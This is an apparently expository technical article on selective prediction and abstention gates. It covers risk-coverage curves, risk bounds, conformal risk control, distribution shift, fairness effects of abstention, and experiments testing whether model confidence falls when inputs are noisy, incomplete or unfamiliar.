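Plotting the fourth column against the third gives the *risk-coverage curve*. A hospital that accepts a risk of 15% can set the threshold at 0.80 and let the robot act on seven readings. A hospital that accepts only 10% has to set it at 0.95, which lets the robot act on three.

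A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the risk. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.92 discards three correct readings but keeps a confident mistake, so the risk rises from 14% to 25%.

The last column shows the result for the same ten readings if the scores ranked every correct reading above every wrong one. If a share *a* of all answers is right, this perfect ranking keeps the risk at zero up to a coverage of *a*, and at any higher coverage *c* the risk is 1 − a/c. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures classifiers against this ideal and calls the shortfall the *selective classification gap*. At 70% coverage, the robot's gap is 14 percentage points.

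### Why ranking matters more than calibration

The robot is overconfident. Its average confidence is 82%, but only 70% of its readings are right. Multiplying every score by 0.85 brings the average down to 70%, which improves calibration. But the ranking of the readings doesn't change, so the risk at each level of coverage stays the same. If the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.68 to match, the robot acts on the same seven readings.

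The same is true of any recalibration that keeps the scores in order. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. *Temperature scaling*, a common recalibration method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. It can reorder a few cases when there are many classes, but in the tests it left the gap largely unchanged while greatly improving calibration. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changed which cases ranked highest. Some recalibration does harm. For example, if a method gives every score between 0.8 and 0.9 the same new value, the gate's selection among those cases is random.

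Calibration still matters when the designer derives the threshold from how bad each outcome would be. The hospital robot's threshold for driving at walking pace, set this way, was 0.9. With the raw scores, five readings pass, one of them wrong. With the rescaled scores, which never exceed 0.85, none do. Chow's rule for rejecting characters also depends on real probabilities. A designer who instead sets the threshold by counting errors in labelled data can use any score that ranks cases well.

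A single threshold also has to suit every kind of case. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a score for how well a caption fits an image. The score works for comparing candidate captions, but its typical value and spread vary between classes of image, so a fixed threshold can be too strict for one class and too lenient for another. They improved the score by comparing each caption with plausible wrong ones for the same image.

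A score that is calibrated within every narrow group of cases also ranks cases well. Rabanser and Papernot describe a practical test for this, which is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. The car that reports 95% confidence in all weather would fail this test, because a second model that accounts for fog would predict its mistakes better.

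### A threshold with a bound on its risk

One error in seven readings says little about the robot's true selective risk. To find out how high the risk could be, Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact bound for counts. If a system makes k errors in m cases on which it acts, the bound b is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. For one error in seven and δ = 0.05, b is 0.52. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the risk is below 52%.

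Even this is too optimistic if the hospital tried several thresholds and kept the one that looked best, since some thresholds look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the labelled cases by confidence and uses binary search to look for a threshold. With 5,000 cases the search takes 13 steps, and the algorithm uses δ/13 instead of δ at each step to allow for the repeated tries. The bound then holds for all 13 thresholds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

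One experiment applied the method to CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, using a network that misclassified about 6.5% of images and setting δ at 0.001. For a target risk of 1%, the network answered 79% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong. At this δ, certifying a risk of 1% would require about 940 accepted examples even if the network made no errors.

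The bound is valid even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score makes the system abstain more. If the score is bad enough, the algorithm may return a bound well above the target.

### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

*Conformal prediction* constructs prediction sets, like those in the X-ray example, that contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls this property "marginal coverage", which does not measure how often a system acts.

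For example, a car might estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its engineers collect 99 estimates with known true distances and sort the errors by size. For α = 0.1, they take the 90th smallest error, say 3 metres, and report each later estimate as a range of plus or minus 3 metres. If the next case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest.

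This argument holds however the car's software works. If the software is bad, the range is wider. The range becomes infinite when there are too few cases (fewer than 99 for α = 0.01).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missing the truth to other losses. Let λ measure how cautious a rule is and let B be the largest possible loss. With n labelled cases and an average loss of R(λ) on them, the method picks the least cautious λ for which

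n / (n + 1) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The second term accounts for the worst possible loss on that case. In one example, software marks the pixels of an image that may belong to a polyp in the gut, and the loss is the share of true polyp pixels it misses. With 1,000 labelled images and α = 0.1, the average loss on those images must be at most 0.0991. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on test images was 0.0987.

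That is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. Across individual splits, the share missed had a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about 45% of splits missed more than 10%, though some of this variation comes from the limited number of test images. A hospital calibrates its software only once, so an average over many calibrations is less useful to it than Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, which limits the chance that a particular calibration gives too high a risk.

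Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. Selective risk can violate this condition, as it did when the robot's selective risk rose from 14% to 25% under a stricter gate. The share of *all* cases in which the robot acts and is wrong does meet the condition, because a stricter gate can only remove such cases. But if the robot acts on half of its cases, a 5% limit on that share allows a selective risk of 10%.

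A dangerous fallback breaks the condition too. If a stricter gate makes a car stop more often in a live lane, it may increase total harm. The paper proves that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever α the designer chose. Two papers partly repair this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can survive if the choice of λ is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case hardly changes it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows the risk to exceed the target by on the order of √(log m / n), for m candidate settings and n labelled cases. With 100 settings and 1,000 cases, this is about 7 percentage points before constants, which is larger than a 5% target.

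### The assumption that the future resembles the calibration data

All these guarantees require the calibration cases and the future cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that every case is drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

Driving data easily violate this assumption. If engineers calibrate a car in summer and people drive it in November, the new cases differ from the calibration cases. Thirty video frames of the same lorry in one second are not thirty independent cases, so an engineer who treats them that way will get a bound that is much too tight.

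In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to such guarantees when the test data no longer match the data used to set the threshold. They took language models that choose from a list of options and tested them on unfamiliar topics, altered option lists and other changes. They certified thresholds with a bound much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, for a target risk of 10% and a 10% chance of failure. If the guarantee had carried over, no more than about three of the 27 tests for each model should have exceeded the target. When the score was simply the model's highest probability, 15 tests exceeded it for a small model and 5 for a larger one. With the same certification but a score trained to predict errors, the counts fell to 5 for the small model and 3 for the larger one.

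On banking queries and financial news, a better threshold could not have made the small model reliable, because even the most confident 5% of its decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. With a target error rate of 5%, thresholds that Saeed and colleagues certified only on familiar data made the system abstain on nearly every unfamiliar input, which avoided errors but made it useless for those inputs.

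### An average guarantee can fail in fog

Even if nothing has changed since calibration, a guarantee that holds on average may not hold in every context. The following invented figures are for a car whose gate has a target risk of 5%.

| Condition | Cases | Car acts | Wrong when acting | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 10,000 | 9,600 | 240 | 96% | 2.5% |
| Fog | 500 | 400 | 220 | 80% | 55% |
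| All | 10,500 | 10,000 | 460 | 95% | 4.6% |

The car meets its target and abstains more often in fog, but when it acts in fog, it is wrong more often than right. Collecting more data of the same kind would only confirm the overall selective risk of 4.6%. If fog accounted for half of all cases, that risk would rise to 26%, even though the car performed no worse in either condition.

Engineers can give fog its own guarantee by calibrating a separate threshold for it, but they then need enough labelled foggy cases, and the car has to recognise fog. Finer divisions soon require far more data. Six attributes, such as fog density and sun angle, with four levels each give 4,096 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% takes 59 error-free cases per combination, or over 240,000 in total, many of them in rare conditions.

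No method can give a useful guarantee for every exact situation unless the designer assumes something about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that without such assumptions, when conditions vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce prediction ranges of infinite average length. The exact mixture of fog, light and speed that a car meets tonight has never occurred before, so the designer cannot bound the error there from past data alone. One possible assumption is that slightly denser fog increases the error only slightly.

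### Certify or refuse

An operator usually needs a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate. A delivery company that promises to be wrong in at most 10% of the cases its robots handle alone could keep that promise by having them handle almost no cases alone. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied what is needed to guarantee both under distribution shift. Their system must answer at least a share β of the new cases, with at most a share α of those answers wrong. It either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements, with at most a probability δ that the certification is wrong, or refuses to certify one.

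The guarantee's two parts, coverage and error rate, require different data. To estimate coverage, the operator runs the gate on cases from the new setting, called the *target*, and counts how often it opens. These cases need no labels. Estimating the error rate requires labels, which exist only for the old setting, called the *source*. The method therefore reweights the source cases to match the target. If fog makes up 5% of source cases and 20% of target cases, each foggy source case counts four times and each clear one 0.84 times. This works only if the system is wrong equally often in the same kind of fog in both settings.

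Refusal is unavoidable if the guarantee is impossible to meet. In the table of ten readings, a risk limit of 15% allows 70% coverage but not 80%. A company that needs 80% coverage cannot reach it within that limit by labeling more readings. A score that ranked the same readings perfectly would allow 80% coverage at a risk of 12.5%.

A method may also have to refuse even when the promise could be kept, because the available data may look the same as in a situation where the promise fails. If the method certified in the first situation, it would also certify in the second, so it has to refuse in both. The two situations can differ in the error rate of some group of cases if there are too few labelled source cases, or in how common the easy cases are if there are too few unlabelled target cases.

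Liu and colleagues calculate how much data prevents this. Let s be the *slack*, the amount by which the largest achievable coverage exceeds β. Let κ be how far the error rate of borderline cases exceeds α. Leaving out constants, certification takes about

β / (κs)² labelled source cases and β / s² unlabelled target cases.

If β is 0.6, κ is 0.2 and s is 0.05, this comes to 6,000 labelled and 240 unlabelled cases. Halving the slack quadruples both numbers. The method also needs to know the weights, such as the factor of four for fog. Liu and colleagues prove that if an operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, then in some settings no valid method can reliably certify, however much data it has. Their practical version assumes the weights are constant within categories the operator fixes in advance.

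They tested the method on simulated data under 1,024 combinations of settings, with at least 1,000 runs for each. They compared it with simpler methods that do not ensure both parts of the guarantee under shift. The last column counts the combinations in which a method failed to meet the guarantee too often for chance to explain.

| Method | Cells certified | Cells with clear violations |
|---|---|---|
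| Full method, true weights known | 583 | 0 |
| Full method, weights estimated | 8 | 0 |
| No check on minimum coverage | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |

The full method never violated its guarantee, but the version an operator could use certified in under 1% of cells. In one setting, that version needed about a million cases to certify every time, 64 times as many as the version given the true weights. The simulations also satisfied the method's assumptions by design. When Liu and colleagues made the weights vary within a category, the method certified guarantees that were false, and its output showed no sign of the problem.

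Their test on real data used written questions. The source was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, and the target was NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. They required answers to at least 60% of the questions, with at most 10% wrong, and tried two language models, Llama-3-8B and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method refused in all 1,000 runs with each model.

Because a method that always refuses might be too cautious, Liu and colleagues used the labelled test questions to estimate the largest coverage possible at 10% error. It was 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek, far below the required 60%. Even at 20% error, DeepSeek would have reached only about 53%. An operator who took the estimates at face value would have accepted the promise for Llama in 99.9% of runs, with 28% of the answers wrong. More data would not have helped, so the operator would have needed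 a better model or a less demanding promise.

### Who bears the remaining errors

An average can hide errors on some groups of people, just as it can hide errors in fog. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five image and text datasets. Abstention raised average accuracy on all five, but it helped groups on which the models were already accurate more than the others. On a language task, letting the model abstain on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

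The cause was a misleading clue. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then confidently miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be untreated. Raising the confidence threshold removes uncertain cases but keeps these confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, when confidence distributions have a simple symmetric shape, abstention helps a group that the model mostly gets right and hurts one that it mostly gets wrong.

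They also found that models trained to be about equally accurate for every group without abstention became more accurate for every group when allowed to abstain. This is only a partial remedy, because the training requires someone to know in advance which groups matter and to label which group each example belongs to.

Later work has found similar gaps and tried to reduce them by changing when the model abstains. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a test on predicting income, ordinary abstention left a 40-percentage-point gap between white men and black women in how often the model wrongly predicted a low income. When the model also abstained from predictions at high risk of unfairness, the widest gap between groups fell to 20 points.

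Too much abstention can also harm particular groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model has fewer examples of small groups, so it tends to be less confident about them and to abstain more. It proposes abstaining only where the data rule out every consistent prediction for a group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. A delivery robot that has seen few wheelchair users may stop and block their way when it is unsure about them, or hit them if it confidently mistakes them for something else. A hospital using the robot would need to measure both coverage and selective risk for wheelchair users, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

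### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also use prediction sets to decide when to ask a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system of this kind. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. Conformal calibration on earlier scenes supplies a cut-off, and the steps above it form the set. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.38 to the metal one, both are in the set and the robot asks which to use. If only one step is in the set, the robot goes ahead with it.

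If the set contains a correct step 90% of the time and the person always picks it when asked, the robot takes a correct step at least 90% of the time. But over five steps with independent errors, the chance that all are correct would be only 59%. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, so the guarantee covers the full sequence of steps.

Its successors were designed to ask fewer questions or to replace some of them with further exploration. *Introspective Planning* (2024) gives the language model worked examples of similar instructions, which helps it rule out unsuitable steps. In *Explore until Confident* (2024), a robot that must answer a question about a building keeps exploring until its calibrated confidence is high enough. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) applies conformal risk control to controllers that software generates from written requirements, with a parameter that orders the decision rules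 from least to most conservative.

KnowNo's guarantee applies to all tasks taken together, whether the robot acts alone or asks for help. Suppose a robot does 100 one-step tasks, acting alone on 50 and asking for help on the other 50, and its prediction sets contain the right step in 90 of them. All ten failures could be among the 50 tasks it did alone. Its selective risk would then be 20%, even though the 90% guarantee holds.

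Saeed and colleagues tested the same rule on their language models, which answered only when the set contained a single option. With sets calibrated for 10% error, the small model answered 54% of the shifted inputs and got 24.5% of those wrong, while the larger one answered 74% and got 12.1% wrong. These error rates were due partly to the shift and partly to calibrating for the wrong quantity. With thresholds certified for selective risk and the score trained to predict errors, the models got 6.4% and 4.8% of their answers wrong, but answered only 38% and 56% of the inputs. A robot calibrated this way would make fewer mistakes on its own and ask for help more often.

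## Experiments on whether confidence falls as evidence gets worse

A hospital that sets its robot's confidence threshold in bright corridors relies on the robot's confidence dropping when the lights fail. The guarantees of selective prediction don't ensure this drop, because they assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so it has to be tested by experiment. Ovadia and colleagues ran a large early experiment in 2019. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they found recalibrating a trained model was not enough once the data changed, while ensembles of models stayed better calibrated.

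Evidence can get worse in at least three ways. *Noisy input* shows the whole scene, but blurred, dark or hazy. *Missing evidence* leaves the input clean but incomplete, as when a camera drops most of its frames. *Unfamiliar objects* are ones the system never learned to recognise, even if the images are sharp and complete.

A model that reads blurred pictures as accurately as sharp ones should be equally confident in both cases, so experiments have to compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy, not with the damage to the input. A gate with a fixed threshold needs a confidence score with two properties, either of which can occur without the other: wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, and the overall level of confidence falls when errors become more common.

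### How accurate a model must be before its confidence helps

Gaus and colleagues studied models that recognise what a person is doing, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Data | Classes | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy at which confidence began to rank errors reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | First-person video | 7 | 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | Worn motion sensors and gaze | 8 | 96.5% | about 70% |
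| GTEA | Activities recorded with gaze | 20 | 46% | about 33% |

To find the figures in the last column, they trained the same model on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the training data, three times each. They measured the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and its errors, where 0 means that uncertainty doesn't help identify wrong answers. They called a model competent for gating once this correlation was reliably above zero in all three runs and varied little between them. Below that point, a gate would reject answers more or less at random.

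The three boundaries differ so much that a designer has to find the boundary for each new task. An accuracy of 33% is respectable with 20 classes, where guessing gives 5%, but the boundary for the iAssist model was about 70% with only eight classes. The boundaries are also approximate, because they come from only five training-set sizes.

Gaus and colleagues compared seven uncertainty scores. Four are computed directly from the model's output probabilities, such as the gap between the two likeliest answers. Two come from running the model 30 times with random parts switched off, and one from combining three separately trained models. On EGO4D, all seven had rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.30. When the same share of cases was accepted under each score, the decisions to act or defer matched those based on entropy, the simplest score, at least 97.8% of the time. Replacing entropy with the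 gap between the top two answers changed the error rate by less than half a percentage point, far less than changing the threshold did.

None of the seven scores separated wrong answers from right ones well, though. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On EGO4D it was between 0.65 and 0.67, so about one time in three the right answer got the higher uncertainty. The choice of score may matter more where some scores are much better than others.

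The paper's collision rates come from an artificial navigation simulation. A robot has to steer left, straight or right through a narrow passage, but the model that guides it recognises human activities, not passages. Gaus and colleagues therefore numbered the seven activities from 0 to 6 and assigned each a direction based on its remainder when divided by three. Activities 0, 3 and 6 mean left, 1 and 4 mean straight, and 2 and 5 mean right. The correct manoeuvre is the one assigned to the true activity.

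If the model mistakes activity 0 for activity 3, the robot still steers left, but if it mistakes 0 for 1, the robot may crash. The numbering of the activities alone determines which mistakes are dangerous. If the activities were equally common and the errors spread evenly, about 24% of errors would be harmless simply because the correct and mistaken activities produce the same steering command.

The collision rates are therefore weak evidence about real navigation. The comparison between scores is sounder, because every score was tested with the same mapping. The simulation also confirmed that the fallback matters greatly, since both collisions and costs rose substantially when the robot deferred by driving straight ahead instead of waiting.

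### Noisy input

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared two kinds of confidence in small models that answer questions about images. One is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. The other is the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer. The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and degraded them by computer in six ways. These are some of the results for one model, Qwen2-VL, which has about two billion parameters:

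| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, word probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate darkness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, so it was nearly useless as a warning. The word probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones well until the pictures became very dark. Accuracy then fell to about chance, but the stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and the word probability by only 0.06.

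Poor ranking is unsurprising at 22% accuracy, because when a model is guessing, no score can separate its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. The serious failure is that the level of confidence hardly changed. A threshold set on bright pictures would have given almost no protection in the dark, when the gate was most needed.

Some of these figures rest on very few errors. The model gave only one wrong answer on the undamaged photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 describes where that single error ranked. The figures for glare (13 errors) and moderate darkness (8) are a little more reliable. A second small model, SmolVLM, also failed in severe darkness, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 42% and its word probabilities ranked errors barely better than chance. Larger models of an earlier generation had a similar weakness. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro,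 2025) found that three leading models estimated their own uncertainty less well as image damage grew, and were overconfident in most of the experiments.

Recalibration on clean data helps only so far. In Ferdous's test, it reduced the calibration error in most conditions but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in severe darkness. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, examined the problem in systems that locate road users in three dimensions, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They measured the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that were correct, first on ordinary driving data and then under ten kinds of simulated damage:

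| Detector | Ordinary data | Damaged data | Ordinary data, recalibrated | Damaged data, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8.6% | 13.0% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar | 15.5% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The recalibration shown here adjusts each class of object separately. It removed at least as many percentage points of error on damaged data as on ordinary data, so it was still useful. But it left most of the error that the damage added. For the camera, damage added about 4.5 points with or without recalibration.

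Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore added an adjustment to the confidence based on how familiar each object is. They measured familiarity by comparing the detector's internal representation of the object with those of objects it detected correctly in training. The adjustment reduced the error on damaged data only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2% for the camera and from 7.1% to 6.9% for the lidar.

### The objects that get no score

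This kind of calibration covers only the objects a detector reports. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. At night, a standard accuracy measure that reflects both missed objects and false alarms fell by 50% to 63%. Yet the calibration error of the three detectors from the widely used YOLO family fell slightly, from about 2% in clear daylight to 1.4% at night.

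The smallest YOLO detector found 49% of the buses in clear daylight but only 9% at night, or five out of 57. Its confidence can be accurate for everything it reports even though it misses the other 52 buses, because missed buses have no confidence score. A gate that reads the scores of detected objects therefore cannot detect these misses. The other two detectors also became less well calibrated, with calibration error rising from 20% to 26% in one and from 44% to 58% in the other.

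The clear images came from a different dataset than the night images, so some of the fall may reflect other differences between the datasets. Buses were also rare in the night scenes. The main problem is that the calibration error leaves out missed objects by definition, and neither point affects this.

Raising the confidence threshold also affects classifiers and detectors differently. A classifier becomes more cautious because it answers less often. A detector discards more of the objects it is unsure about, and a car relying on it may then drive as if the road were empty. To miss fewer pedestrians, the detector needs a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

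In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a report on work in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a threshold on clear days so that a detector would miss at most 20% of objects. With the same threshold at night, the detector missed 28% to 36%. Separate night-time thresholds brought the figure back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make a car brake constantly. No threshold could have recovered every object, because the detector missed 11% to 18% of them even at its lowest setting.

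On another set of images, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog, while using a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses below 20%. To use these thresholds, a car would have to identify the weather, and the methods Taylor and colleagues tried for estimating it from camera images did not distinguish fog from other weather.

Even a correct weather label may not be a reliable guide to the quality of the evidence. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, fog hardly affected any of the detectors. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that lidar detected objects more accurately as snowfall got heavier. The falling snow added noise, but objects returned more laser points, which more than made up for it. They suspect that snow lying on vehicles increases the vehicles' surface area and scatters more light back to the sensor. A rule that withdrew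 authority in heavy snow would have restricted these systems when they were detecting vehicles best, though it might still be right for other reasons, such as reduced tyre grip.

### Missing evidence

Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received either 15 to 18 frames from each video or only six, and had to state its confidence in each answer. Ortiz then accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.71.

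| | 15 to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a gate | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Median stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Coverage with the gate | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 9.4% | 9.3% |

When the model lost two thirds of its frames, its mean confidence fell by only about 3% and its median confidence did not change. Ortiz concludes from this that the model "does not recognize when it has insufficient evidence to answer reliably."

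The paper's own figures support a milder conclusion. A video often shows the same thing in many frames, as Ortiz acknowledges, so losing two thirds of the frames doesn't mean losing two thirds of the information. Without a gate, the error rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points and mean confidence fell by 2.8 points, which is close to the fall expected from a well-calibrated score.

The median is a poor measure of the change because the model used only a few confidence values, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The share of answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 fell from 64% to 55%, but the median would have moved only if that share had dropped below half. The gate accepted ten percentage points fewer answers and kept its error rate near 9%. An operator who had committed to an error rate of at most 10% would have met that commitment, but not a commitment to keep accepting the same share of answers.

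Ortiz illustrates overconfidence with a question about how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With all the frames, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00. With six frames, it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70. That confidence may be too high, but it is just below the threshold of 0.71, so the gate would have rejected the answer.

The overall figures do hide a failure, however. Ortiz used 100 questions of each type, and the gate treated them very differently:

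| Type of question | Accepted, 15 to 18 frames | Wrong | Accepted, 6 frames | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (why or how) | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Temporal (what happened when) | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Descriptive (what, who or where) | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |

On causal and temporal questions, the gate became stricter and its accepted answers became more accurate. On descriptive questions, it accepted as many answers as before, and nearly twice as many of them were wrong. A possible reason is that gaps in a video are obvious when a question is about the order of events. When a question is about an object and the only frame that shows it is gone, the remaining frames contain no sign that it was ever there. The difference is only five answers, so it should be tested on a larger set of questions.

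Ortiz also measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the five options. With six frames spread over the whole video, accuracy fell by about one percentage point and this confidence rose by half a point, which is too small a change to mean much. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while mean confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. This result supports Ortiz's conclusion better than the median does, because accuracy clearly fell while confidence barely changed.

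Gaus and colleagues also tested missing evidence by randomly removing half the frames from their recordings. On iAssist, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.5% and mean uncertainty rose by half. On EGO4D, accuracy slipped to 60.8% and mean uncertainty rose by about 1%, while uncertainty ranked errors as well as before.

One of their results is harder to accept. They report that when frames were removed, the "execution error" was 11.5% with a threshold that accepted 80% of the undamaged EGO4D cases, and 38.8% without the gate. But on undamaged data, even the most confident tenth of cases had an error rate of 19.9%. It would be odd for the error rate to be much lower with worse input and a looser threshold if confidence ranked the cases only equally well.

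The paper does not define execution error for this test or state how many cases the gate accepted. The gate cannot have accepted 80% of them, because 39.2% of all answers were wrong. Even if every rejected case were wrong, errors would remain in 19.2% of all cases, or 24% of accepted cases. Both figures are well above the 11.5% execution error.

A likelier reading is that the gate accepted far fewer cases, and that the 11.5% counts wrong actions as a share of all cases. If the robot acted on 38% of cases and was wrong in 30% of those, for example, the result would be about 11.5%. The thresholds point the same way. The paper gives a threshold of 0.476 and a mean uncertainty of 0.803 on undamaged data. If uncertainty ran from 0 to 1 and 80% of cases were at or below 0.476, the mean could be at most

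0.8 × 0.476 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.58.

The two numbers must therefore be on different scales. If the software compared them directly, it would have rejected many more cases than intended. That is a guess, but until someone checks, the 11.5% is not evidence that gating works unusually well when frames are missing.

On GTEA, the gate left the error rate unchanged at 56%. Gaus and colleagues attribute this to the model being close to the boundary of competence. But at 46% accuracy, the model was 13 points above its boundary, while the EGO4D model was only about 5 points above its own, and the two models ranked errors about equally well. The error rate would also have stayed the same if the gate had accepted almost every case.

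Confidence therefore gives a partial warning of missing evidence, and a weaker one when the missing part leaves no visible gap. Ortiz recommends monitoring the input directly, including how many frames arrive and how much of the video they span, because the share of accepted answers changes too little to reveal the problem.

### Unfamiliar objects

Gaus and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar activities by leaving about a fifth of the classes out of training. If uncertainty is a useful warning, it should be higher for these classes than for familiar ones. The AUROC, here the chance that an unfamiliar case gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one, was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on EGO4D.

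All three are at or below chance. On EGO4D, the model's average confidence was 74% for activities it had never learned and 66% for those it had. Gaus and colleagues think the new activities looked and moved much like familiar ones, so the model confidently assigned each to its nearest known class. Raising the confidence threshold would have made matters worse by removing more familiar cases than unfamiliar ones.

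EGO4D has only seven activity classes, so leaving out a fifth of them means leaving out one or two, and the exact figure depends heavily on which ones. Leaving out the rarest activities instead of random ones raised the AUROC to 0.67. Confidence may therefore give some warning of objects that look very different from anything in the training data. It does worst with objects that resemble familiar ones, such as a mobility scooter that looks like a parked motorcycle.

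A model that must choose from a fixed list also has no way to answer "none of these". Its probabilities add up to one over the classes it knows, so evidence against most of them raises its confidence in the rest. Gaus and colleagues recommend a separate mechanism for detecting new classes.

### Conditions outside the training range

Numerical predictions raise the same problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The methods give a range instead of a single number, and each range was supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time.

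They tested each method under three conditions. In the easiest, new cases came from the same source as the training data. In the middle one, new cases were skewed towards one end of that data's range, such as older concrete or hotter days. In the hardest, new cases lay entirely outside that range or came from a new situation, such as an engine fault absent from the training data.

On familiar data, the ranges given by methods based on conformal prediction contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. In the middle condition, most methods' ranges contained it only slightly less often on average, but usually another 5 to 10 percentage points less often in their worst subgroup. In the hardest condition, the 11 methods that always gave a range captured the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average, and no method was consistently better than the rest.

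Methods built on decision trees failed because they repeat the last value they learned when a case falls outside the range of their training data. In one dataset on the heating needs of buildings, the models had learned from buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25%. For a ratio of 40%, a tree-based method predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Its prediction ranges contained the true value for only 2% of the buildings, but they did not widen, so a gate that relied on their width would have detected no drop in confidence.

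Gaussian processes, which are designed to become less certain further from their data, did widen their ranges. On a dataset about ship engines, one version's ranges contained every true value, but only because they were twice as wide as the full spread of possible values. A range that wide is useful as a warning but not as a basis for action. How quickly the ranges widened depended on a mathematical setting that could not be chosen using the familiar data.

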